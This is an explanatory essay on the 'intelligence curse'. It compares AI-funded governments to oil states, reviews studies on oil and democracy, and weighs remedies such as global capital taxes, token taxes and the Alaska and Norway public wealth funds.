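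The share of government revenue that comes from AI companies could indicate whether the resource curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil in these two countries, a government would depend much less on taxing its people's wages.

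Laine argues that whoever holds power when AI replaces labour would keep it. At present, talent is hard to buy. Rich investors often can't recognise a brilliant scientist or founder, there are few to hire, and many care more about their work than about pay. So people who start with nothing can still outcompete the rich. AI would remove these obstacles, because anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best AI scientist as they liked. A venture capital fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders.

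Laine doesn't expect politics to undo this. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. In his best case, everyone lives well in a society like a richer and more unequal Norway, but nobody can move up in it. In a worse case, a permanent aristocracy descends from the people who owned the most when AI arrived.

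Britain's landowners seem to contradict Laine's prediction, since they owned most of the land and still lost control of the country. But voters and two world wars caused much of that loss, which fits the argument of *The Great Leveler*. Millidge's explanation, that newcomers keep part of the value they create, also depends on newcomers having skills that the old owners can't buy. If anyone with money can buy those skills in the form of AI, human newcomers lose that advantage. Laine's prediction is therefore plausible for rivalry among people, as long as the owners can control their AI and voters can't tax the owners.

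### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross tested the effect of oil on democracy with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and compared its score with its exports of oil, gas and coal five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He controlled for income, the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership and the state's earlier democracy score.

States with more oil were less democratic. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports, roughly a typical difference between countries, was associated with a democracy score 0.49 points lower. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45 percent of GDP, lost 1.5 points. The loss was greatest in poor countries. Ross estimates that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income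 were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

Ross looked at how governments raise and spend money to learn whether this happens because rulers no longer need their people. States that relied more on taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic. But accounting for these taxes reduced oil's estimated effect by only 17 percent, and their influence faded within two or three years. Government spending, which can buy people's loyalty, accounted for about 7 percent of the effect, and military budgets for about 6 percent. Most of the effect remains unexplained, so the evidence that oil is linked to autocracy is much stronger than the evidence that the link exists because rulers no longer have to bargain with citizens over taxes.

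Food exports were associated with slightly more democracy, and other farm exports had no clear effect. Farming employs many people and its income mostly goes to private growers, whereas oil fields need few workers and their income usually goes to the state. This pattern also fits the idea that people keep more political influence where others need their work, though it may only show that governments find farm income harder to collect.

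Comparing countries can also mislead. A state with a weak tax office and a long history of strongmen may rely on oil because it can't collect taxes, and the same history may keep it undemocratic. Researchers can reduce this problem with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. When Ross used them, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a result he mentions only in a footnote.

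In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for natural resources to make countries less democratic. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected and that eight might have suffered.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and got a different answer for recent decades. Most of the two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effect, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. The difference was fivefold when the threshold for counting as an oil producer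 was raised to $500 per person. Andersen and Ross also found the post-1980 effect when they compared each country with itself over time.

They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the profit went to the state. If that is right, a country's AI industry would free its government from needing its citizens only once the government collected a large part of the industry's income. A tax on AI that covered everyone's living costs would therefore also make the state less dependent on its citizens' work.

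Andersen and Ross make the stronger argument about the period since 1980, because Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 states had no comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic, but other countries did so faster. Some doubt remains, since the change coincided with the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil. The method removes changes that affected the whole world in a given year, but not changes confined to one region.

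The effect also isn't universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Together, the studies suggest that oil helps autocrats stay in power, but they give little reason to think that it brings down an established democracy.

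### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

People could lose more than political rights, so the comparison below also covers living standards. The income figures are rounded World Bank figures for 2023. The schooling figures come from a recent UN Development Programme report, and the freedom figures from a recent report by Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties. Drago and Laine take the child mortality figures for Oman and Equatorial Guinea from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog.

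| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income per person | about $100,000 | about $20,000 | about $5,000 |
| Average schooling of adults | about 13 years | about 12 years | under 9 years |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | about 3 | 9 | 109 |
| Freedom score out of 100 | almost 100 | about 25 | about 5 |

The World Bank classifies Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries, and the UN Development Programme puts both in its top category for human development. Some writers on AI nevertheless describe the Gulf states as if they resembled Equatorial Guinea. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

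Averages can hide poverty, but child mortality is hard to reduce while most families are destitute. In Oman it fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the average for the Middle East was 32. The Gulf states have many badly paid migrant workers, but these are not citizens. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a better example of mass poverty amid natural wealth. An estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to World Bank figures that Drago and Laine quote.

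Oman did much better than Equatorial Guinea with a similar amount of oil money. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, both had autocratic rulers who stayed in power for decades, and between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Eibl and Hertog think the outcome depends on whether rulers fear a revolt. They expect an oil-rich autocrat to keep the money for himself and his allies unless he needs to pacify everyone else. Oman's sultan had to fight a rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s, and he expanded public services rapidly.

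In a made-up example, such a ruler receives 100 a year from oil and could spend 20 of it on schools and clinics. Without them, rebels have a 30 percent chance of overthrowing him, so he keeps 70 on average. With them, the chance falls to 5 percent, so he keeps 95 percent of the remaining 80, or 76, on average. A purely selfish ruler would therefore build the schools and clinics.

Now suppose AI surveillance reduces the two risks to 10 and 2 percent. He can expect to keep 90 if he spends nothing on his people and about 78 if he looks after them, so he closes the schools. But if AI also raises his income to 1,000 and the services still cost 20, he can expect to keep 900 without them and about 960 with them. In a very rich economy, even a slight risk of revolt could lead him to feed and house everyone. If the risk fell to zero, he would have no selfish reason to spend anything.

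This reasoning gives him no motive to hold free elections, in which he could lose everything. So a government that can live without its citizens' taxes may still provide for them while denying them any say. Oman and its richer neighbours do this. Norway provides for its citizens and gives them a say, while Equatorial Guinea does neither. The intelligence curse is therefore two separate dangers. Oil states give good reason to expect AI to help autocrats keep power, but they don't show that most people would become poor.

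Oman does not reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler who paid for peace under threat could stop paying once the threat had gone. They expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts hopeless. The example supports their argument, since only the ruler's fear or goodwill keeps the services open. People in such a country could live comfortably for generations, but they would have no way to resist if a later ruler withdrew those services.

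### What oil states still need people for

Oil has never made a government fully independent of people. The government has to sell the oil abroad, so foreign customers can pressure it by refusing to buy. It also needs engineers, officials and soldiers. Ross notes that Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979. The Shah still fell that year. Striking oil workers had cut off exports, and the army eventually declared itself neutral. Neither could have happened if machines had replaced the oil workers and soldiers.

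Oil runs out, and its price can collapse. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries while loosening some restrictions on women, which makes sense for a country that expects to need more of its people's work. AI doesn't run out, so a government funded by AI would have less reason to prepare for a future in which it needed its citizens again.

The comparison with oil may understate the danger, because a government with enough AI could replace its soldiers, tax inspectors and censors as well as its taxpayers. If its AI companies sold mainly to each other and to the state, foreign customers would have less influence over the government. But few countries could be this self-sufficient, because making advanced chips depends on suppliers in several countries.

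*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Laws control people by threatening to punish them, which doesn't work on an AI, and AI agents also lack the loyalty and sense of honour that strong states rely on. A regime could end up with machines it can't control and many angry, unemployed citizens. This is a real danger for a dictator whose AI is unreliable, but his citizens can't rely on it to protect them. The better researchers get at making AI obedient, the safer he becomes, because an obedient AI would be more dependable than soldiers who might refuse to shoot their neighbours.

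Norway's success also doesn't show that democracy can survive when the state has no use for its people's work. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, which clearly helped it handle the large income. But if oil supplies 30 percent of the state's revenue, the other 70 percent comes from elsewhere, much of it from people's work and spending, so the state still needs them.

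Botswana is a somewhat closer test. Its mineral exports were 35 percent of GDP in 1995, the highest share on Ross's list and more than twice Norway's share for oil. It has also held regular competitive elections since independence in 1966. But its government still needs people to run its mines, ministries and army. No country has combined democracy with an economy and a security force that could run without people.

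### Would the remedies make governments need people again?

Drago and Laine propose to guard against catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy. It is useful to ask of each proposal what a government would lose if its citizens stopped cooperating. The proposal restores some of the government's old dependence on them if it would lose a lot, but if it would lose nothing, people are relying on rules or goodwill.

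The first proposal is to protect the world against misuse of AI by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases, rewriting vulnerable software and researching how to keep AI under human control. Drago and Laine want these measures partly because they fear the reaction to a disaster. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic, governments might put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then control most of the economy. The measures could prevent that, but they would not make people's work more valuable or governments more reliant on their citizens. The proposal would mainly make the second one safer, since giving everyone powerful AI would also give it to terrorists.

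Spreading AI is the only proposal that directly makes governments depend on their citizens again. Drago and Laine want companies to build tools that make people better at their jobs instead of replacing them. They also want cheap models that small firms can adapt to their local knowledge, and affordable computers to run them on. As long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone, governments and employers have a reason to educate people and keep them content.

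Drago and Laine admit that this can't last forever. In April 2025 they expected people to keep an advantage in long and poorly defined tasks for at least a few years. That may be optimistic, given how quickly Claude took on research work at Anthropic in 2026. Companies also have little reason to build a tool that needs a person if they could sell a cheaper system that doesn't. Still, a few more years could matter a lot if people used them to acquire property and pass laws while they still had leverage.

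For the longer term, Drago and Laine want each person to have AI agents closely aligned with their own wishes. The agents would earn money for their owner and the government would tax the owner, so the state's revenue would again come from its citizens' income. But the government might collect more by seizing the agents. Suppose an agent earns $100,000 a year and its owner pays $30,000 in tax. If the government ran the agent without the owner, it could collect the whole $100,000. Even if the owner's judgement had contributed half of the earnings, the government would still get $50,000. It would need the owner's cooperation only if the owner contributed more than 70 percent.

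Even if an agent refused to work for anyone but its owner, the government could run a fresh copy of the same model. Personal agents would therefore spread wealth without giving people much leverage, unless they knew something that the AI couldn't learn or replace. Owners would instead depend on the law against seizing their agents. Similarly, Drago and Laine's proposed ban on AI owning assets or sitting on company boards would keep people formally in charge only as long as somebody enforced it.

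Their third group of proposals would strengthen that law and the institutions behind it. They recommend tighter rules on campaign money and corruption, and courts and parliaments fast enough to keep up with an executive that uses AI. Politicians could also use AI to learn in detail what voters want, and the public could use it to track which companies lobbied for a bill. If people lose their work, a public fund could pay them a share of the profits from automation, or a constitution could require the state to meet their basic needs.

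These measures mostly replace economic dependence with legal obligation. A minister who can lose an election still needs voters, even if she doesn't need their taxes, but only if the people with weapons would remove her when she lost. Drago and Laine concede that institutions alone won't be stable under the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution gives the state power over those who live on it, so payments could even weaken people's position. If a government can stop the payments, recipients have a reason to stay quiet, so the rules would have to take away that power.

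The history of oil states suggests a measure that Drago and Laine don't list. A country could require that people rather than machines hold a large share of the posts in its army, police and tax offices. A president who ignored an election would then need thousands of people to go along with him, as he does today. The government would again depend on its citizens even if AI produced everything else, and the policy would cost little in a very rich economy. The main obstacle is military competition, since a country that kept people in its army might lose a war against one that didn't. Keeping people in the police and tax offices would be much less risky, because they don't have to fight foreign armies.

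## A global tax on capital: the proposal of Trammell and Patel

A government that can no longer fund itself by taxing wages has to tax something else. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, Trammell and Patel argue that governments should tax capital in every country at once, with higher rates on larger fortunes. Without such a tax, they expect almost everything to end up with the people who are richest when machines replace labour, or with their heirs. They assume that demand for human services won't be strong enough to prevent this.

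### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

The essay's title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) by the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because they can pay for better advice. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns.

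But owning most of something makes people rich only if it earns a lot. Two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a small part of the economy. Piketty's argument therefore requires capital's share of income to stay high as capital accumulates. In the earlier example of one worker whose machines multiply a hundredfold, the owners' total income rises fortyfold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, but falls by 98 percent if it is 0.5. Trammell and Patel compare this fall to the owners of desert oases all digging until the desert becomes a swamp. The owners would have far more water to sell, but hardly anyone would pay for it.

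Most evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements, as in the case where owners lose. The essay cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, they would have more reason to improve the robots, because making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. If capital could already grow without workers, better technology should have kept speeding up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

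Piketty's main evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when they had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the pattern expected under complementarity after he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changes in prices. The recent fall in the American labour share fits their account less well, though weaker competition or new technology could explain it.

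If they are right, capital accumulation has limited its own effect on inequality by lowering returns and raising wages. Full automation would remove this limit, because another robot would be useful without another worker. Inequality can also grow before then. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) shows in a model that automation makes incomes more unequal by raising the return to wealth as well as changing wages.

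### Who would own the machines

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

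If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for American incomes would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Returns would probably differ, however. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A typical American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value lies in the building and in being near other people. Neither the building nor its location would be of much use for making robots, so homeowners would gain less from a rush to buy land than farmers would.

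The highest returns may come from new AI companies, which ordinary savers mostly can't invest in. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel think the share has grown partly because more of a firm's value now lies in secret technology, which small investors can't assess. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, since a company has little reason to list its shares if the public has hardly any money to buy them.

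Unequal access to private companies already seems to contribute a lot to wealth inequality. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, estimate that it can account for half to two thirds of the rise since 1979 in the richest 1 percent's share of American wealth. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, attribute 26 percent of the growth in the top 0.5 percent's share between 2010 and 2022 to rich investors' excess returns on young companies. They also find that money from rich individuals made startups 5.6 percent more likely to stay private. The two estimates of wealth shares cover different groups and periods, and both depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise.

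### How small differences in returns add up

If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows 5 percent a year while the other grows 4 percent, the first will be 2.6 times as large as the second after 100 years and about 120 times as large after 500. Returns in a fully automated economy could be much higher, and the gaps between them wider. With returns of 50 and 40 percent, the first fortune would be almost 1,000 times as large as the second after 100 years.

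Today, fortunes rarely keep growing for that long, because heirs spend them and new companies take business from old ones. Trammell and Patel expect trusts to limit what heirs spend. Like Laine, they also expect existing owners to buy AI entrepreneurs instead of losing business to human ones. A family that did spend its capital could not earn it back through work. American law requires foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would barely slow the growth of a foundation earning 50 percent.

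How people invest would matter as well as how much they save. A bet that is equally likely to triple a fortune or wipe it out has a high average return, but fewer than one in a thousand people who made it ten times in a row would have anything left. In the long run, most wealth would belong to people who started rich, saved nearly everything, and took enough risk to grow their wealth but not so much that they went bankrupt.

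Poor countries would face the same problem as poor families. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and know-how raises output quickly. If machines could run without workers, this advantage would disappear. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as the United States would stay about ten times poorer, even if it saved the same share of its income and earned the same return.

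Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf, where energy is plentiful. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

### What the tax would do

The proposed tax would have to stop large fortunes from outgrowing small ones. For the two families earning 5 and 4 percent, an annual tax of just under 1 percent on the faster-growing fortune would be enough. If they earned 50 and 40 percent, the tax would have to be almost 7 percent.

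Trammell and Patel think such a tax would be easier to defend than high taxes are now, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The essay particularly recommends taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they hadn't yet spent because they died sooner than they had planned for. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing the living would.

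A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would interfere less with investment than a tax on capital. But people who reinvested almost everything would pay little until they spent it, and meanwhile they could keep gathering capital and the power that comes with it. Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital directly because they want to spread both more widely.

This would make the economy grow more slowly. Today, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so a country that saves less ends up poorer but not permanently slower. In a fully automated economy, growth would depend on how much output people turned into new machines:

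growth = sA − d

The economy grows at a yearly rate of sA − d, where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is what one unit of machines produces in a year, and d is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. If A is 0.5, d is 0.1 and people reinvest 60 percent of output, the economy grows 20 percent a year. If a tax reduces reinvestment to 50 percent, it grows 15 percent. After twenty years, the untaxed economy is 38 times its original size and the taxed one 16 times. People with no capital would be better off in the smaller economy if they received a share of it through the tax.

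The essay also suggests cheaper measures that would slow the divergence without taxing capital. Governments could let banks invest small savers' deposits more freely, make it easier for companies to list their shares, or require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. They might also have to limit how fast poor people could spend their capital, since anyone who used it up would have nothing to live on.

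### Why it would have to be global

Owners can avoid a national tax by making new investments elsewhere, without moving existing factories. For example, an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries might respond to a tax increase in one by reinvesting all her profits in the other. If she earns 5 percent a year, it takes more than eight years before she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other, but if she earns 100 percent, it takes less than one year. The shift happens even sooner if equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly.

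Workers currently limit this, because a factory needs people who can run it. An automated factory could go anywhere with enough energy and materials, including international waters or eventually space.

Tax havens would also be harder to punish. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Even Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because the American economy was so much larger than the Swiss one. If capital alone could produce growth, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make it easier to monitor agreements and commit to enforcing them, but admit that this hope is tenuous.

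Land can't move abroad, and a tax on it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But a government can't collect more than the land earns, because then nobody would want to own it. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, so such a tax could support a modest welfare state but couldn't stop the wealth gap between the owners of machines and everyone else from widening.

### Would workers end up paying?

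In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that even a perfectly coordinated global tax could hurt workers. Owners who couldn't move their capital could still save less, leaving fewer machines for everyone. His argument applies mainly to the decades in which production still needs people.

A Cobb-Douglas economy in which capital receives a third of income shows how this works. Savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax and will supply any amount of capital at that rate. If the government takes 20 percent of capital income, capital has to earn 5 percent before tax. People therefore invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Without depreciation, the capital stock shrinks by 28 percent and wages fall by 11 percent. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be about 1.6 percent worse off than without the tax.

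The damage to wages could get worse as automation advances. Under the same assumptions about savers, each 1 percent increase in the return that capital must earn lowers wages by about 0.5 percent when capital's share of income is a third, and by about 2.3 percent when its share is 70 percent.

Albrecht also doubts that labour's share will ever reach zero. He thinks AI could push capital's share to 60 or 70 percent, but that it would reach 100 percent only if machines replaced people perfectly or capital grew forever. For capital to grow forever, its return has to stay high enough to cover depreciation and make saving worthwhile. Rapid progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, new machines must always earn more than 33 percent a year.

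He is right that easy substitution alone doesn't guarantee a labour share of zero. But obsolescence is probably less of an obstacle than he suggests. If a chip loses value because better chips have become cheaper, its owner loses money, but the same money now buys more computing power. Demand can also grow faster than the technology improves. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that renting an H100 chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

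Albrecht's objection to the tax is also much weaker if full automation arrives. Capital can grow without limit only if it keeps earning more than savers require, and a government can tax part of that surplus without stopping investment. If machines earn 20 percent after depreciation and savers require only 4, a tax that takes 8 points still leaves them 12. And if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, having fewer machines doesn't lower wages.

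The best time for the tax is therefore late in the transition, when workers no longer depend on new investment for higher wages. But by then they may have lost the leverage to get it passed. Voters could instead pass a law early, with rates that rise only as labour's share of income falls. This would only partly solve the problem, because investors who expected the higher rates might invest less in advance.

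### Taxing tokens instead

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

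The tax would go to the customer's country, wherever the data centre is. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect money from American AI companies, which couldn't avoid the tax by moving their computers. Unlike a national tax on capital, this would help countries that own little AI capital.

Cloud companies, which run many AI models on their own computers, would check the token counts and report the tax due. If they couldn't verify a count from outside the model, they would charge a standard rate based on average use. Norway has used a similar method to keep oil companies from understating their income. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the AI system. Irwin and colleagues admit that reliable outside checks and standard rates don't exist yet, so for now every audit would require looking inside the system, which companies would resist to protect their secrets.

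An AI company could cheat by counting the same text as fewer tokens, hiding the tokens a model uses to reason, or secretly switching to a cheaper model. Anyone could also download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no cloud company would see it. To catch them, governments might need an international register of advanced chips. The United States might retaliate, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. To address this, the proposal calls for several countries to act together.

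A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final customers, so as not to discourage companies from investing in AI. It would tax a person who asked a chatbot for a recipe but not a bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI. It would therefore do little to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers, which is one of the main reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing AI. In a production web, where automated firms mostly sell to each other, the tax would miss most of the economy.

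Falling prices would also shrink the revenue. If the price of a token fell by 90 percent and people used five times as many, a 10 percent tax would bring in half as much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly finds that a tax on AI software would eventually raise almost nothing. In its model, once AI can do all essential work, software is plentiful but the hardware that runs it, such as chips and robots, is scarce, so hardware earns nearly all income. The study ranks the token tax as the least effective way to reduce inequality in the long run, although it could help at first.

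The same study favours taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income, or giving people a share of the capital itself. A basic income would have to rise with capital income. If it started at 20 percent of the average income and stayed fixed while the economy grew 15 percent a year, it would be only about 1 percent of the average after twenty years. Capital owners would have a strong reason to lobby for a fixed amount.

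The study also discusses a proposal to sell permits for building robots and computing capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. Owners would find this harder to evade, because they would have to pay before they had anything to hide or move. But the study doesn't model how taxes affect saving, so its ranking is no answer to Albrecht's objection.

### Depending on the government that pays

All these taxes would make governments less dependent on their citizens' work, as oil revenue does. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens, but a later government could repeal the law or keep the money. Imas told Patel that he worries about a basic income for the same reason.

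Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being needed. People might keep some power because they could threaten to do a lot of damage, for example by releasing a virus, and a society could deliberately preserve a safer form of that leverage. Trammell and Patel compare this to physical fitness, which people used to get from hard work and now get from going to the gym.

One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment that a virus would mostly kill people, and a government run by machines could survive it. Such a government would also have a reason to see a large, free population as a threat. The comparison with the gym is also weak because people can exercise without anyone's permission, while keeping political power requires the cooperation of whoever controls the police and the army.

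In the interview with Patel, Trammell suggested that a government could use a broad tax, for example on consumption, to buy company shares and give them to everyone. People would then receive dividends as owners, and to cut off that income, a hostile government would have to confiscate their shares rather than stop a payment. Confiscation would be more visible and, as long as the government obeyed the courts, probably harder to get away with.

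## Publicly owned funds: Alaska and Norway

Alaskans and Norwegians already get an income from investments they own together. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend out of invested oil money, and Norway uses a much larger oil fund to help pay for public services. A country that owned shares in AI companies could use the same methods to support people who had lost their work to machines. Trammell suggested that people should hold shares of their own, but Alaskans and Norwegians do not, so what they receive depends on politicians' decisions.

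### Where the money comes from and where it goes

According to The Intercept (2018), the idea for Alaska's fund dates from when Jay Hammond was mayor of the borough of Bristol Bay and noticed that almost none of the profit from its salmon went to local people. He proposed a tax on the catch to pay for an investment fund with yearly dividends, but voters rejected it. In 1976, as governor, he pushed for a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25 percent of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund, and voters approved it.

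Alaska owns its Permanent Fund, and a public corporation manages it. The constitution prohibits spending the principal, but legislators can spend the earnings. By law they withdraw 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund at $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents.

The $3.8 billion comes to about $5,100 per resident, but most of it pays for state services. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) put the cost of that year's dividends at $685 million, or 18 percent of the $3.8 billion. In 2026 each eligible resident received $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs.

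Norway's fund receives all of the state's net income from oil and gas, including taxes on oil companies and profits from the state's stakes in oilfields. The finance ministry holds the fund on behalf of the people, and a branch of the central bank invests it entirely abroad. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) values it at $2.3 trillion, or about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents.

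Norway does not send its citizens cheques from its fund. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits what they spend from the fund, on average over the years, to its expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. At the fund's current value, 3 percent is 660 billion kroner, or about $12,300 per resident, which helps pay for things like hospitals and pensions.

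### How secure the payments have been

By 2016 the oil price had collapsed, and Alaska had a large deficit and no revenue from a state income or sales tax. A formula in state law would have paid each resident about $2,050, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money, so each resident received $1,022.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. The Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in 2017. The state constitution generally prohibits reserving revenue for one purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for putting royalties into the fund, but not for paying out its earnings. The dividend is therefore an ordinary budget item that legislators must approve every year and the governor can veto.

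Legislators have ignored the formula ever since. Mike Dunleavy became governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but he couldn't deliver them. In 2025 he proposed about $3,900 per person, and legislators approved $1,000. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls this the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. According to Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), the formula would have paid roughly $3,900 again in 2026. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates that residents lost $1.8 billion in total.

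Poorer families lose the largest share of their income because the cut is the same for everyone. A cut of $2,700 per person costs a family of four $10,800, which is 18 percent of an income of $60,000 but less than 2 percent of an income of $600,000. However, full dividends would have used around 60 percent of what the fund sends to the state, so legislators would have had to introduce new taxes or spend much less on services.

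Voters do have some influence. The Juneau Empire notes that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, an election year, and $1,312 in 2023.

Norway's rule has less legal force than Alaska's formula because it is only a guideline that most parties in parliament accept. It allows extra spending in a recession. Governments exceeded the limit in the early 2000s after share prices fell, in 2009 during the financial crisis, and in 2020 during the pandemic. Each time, they later brought spending back within the limit.

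But Norway's rule has also been much easier to keep. At the end of 2001 the fund held about 600 billion kroner, so the 4 percent limit allowed about 25 billion of spending. The limit is now 3 percent, but the fund has grown so much that this allows more than 25 times as much. Norwegian politicians have rarely had to choose between the rule and the services voters expect, a choice Alaskan politicians face every year.

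### What protects a payment from the government of the day

IPPR's *A citizen's income and wealth fund for the UK* says Alaska chose to pay dividends partly because some supporters hoped that people who received a yearly payment would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to raid it. This may have helped protect the principal, which nobody has spent in fifty years, but it didn't protect the dividend, because legislators can cut that without touching the principal.

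Inflation can erode even the principal. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that, for the second year in a row, legislators moved none of the earnings into the principal to make up for inflation. If prices rise 3 percent a year, two missed transfers reduce the principal's purchasing power by almost 6 percent.

The dividend is vulnerable mainly because the government needs the same money. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026), the fund now provides more than 60 percent of the state revenue that legislators can spend freely. If AI replaced most workers, a national fund might have to pay for courts, hospitals and the army as well as dividends, because there would be few wages left to tax. Politicians would then have a stronger reason to cut the dividend.

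A constitution could protect the dividend by reserving a fixed share of each year's withdrawal for residents. Dunleavy proposed reserving half in 2021, but the legislature didn't adopt it. Half of a $3.8 billion withdrawal would have paid about 600,000 people roughly $3,200 each, and neither a veto nor a budget vote could have reduced the payment. Such a rule would work only while the government obeyed the courts.

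### How large a fund people would need
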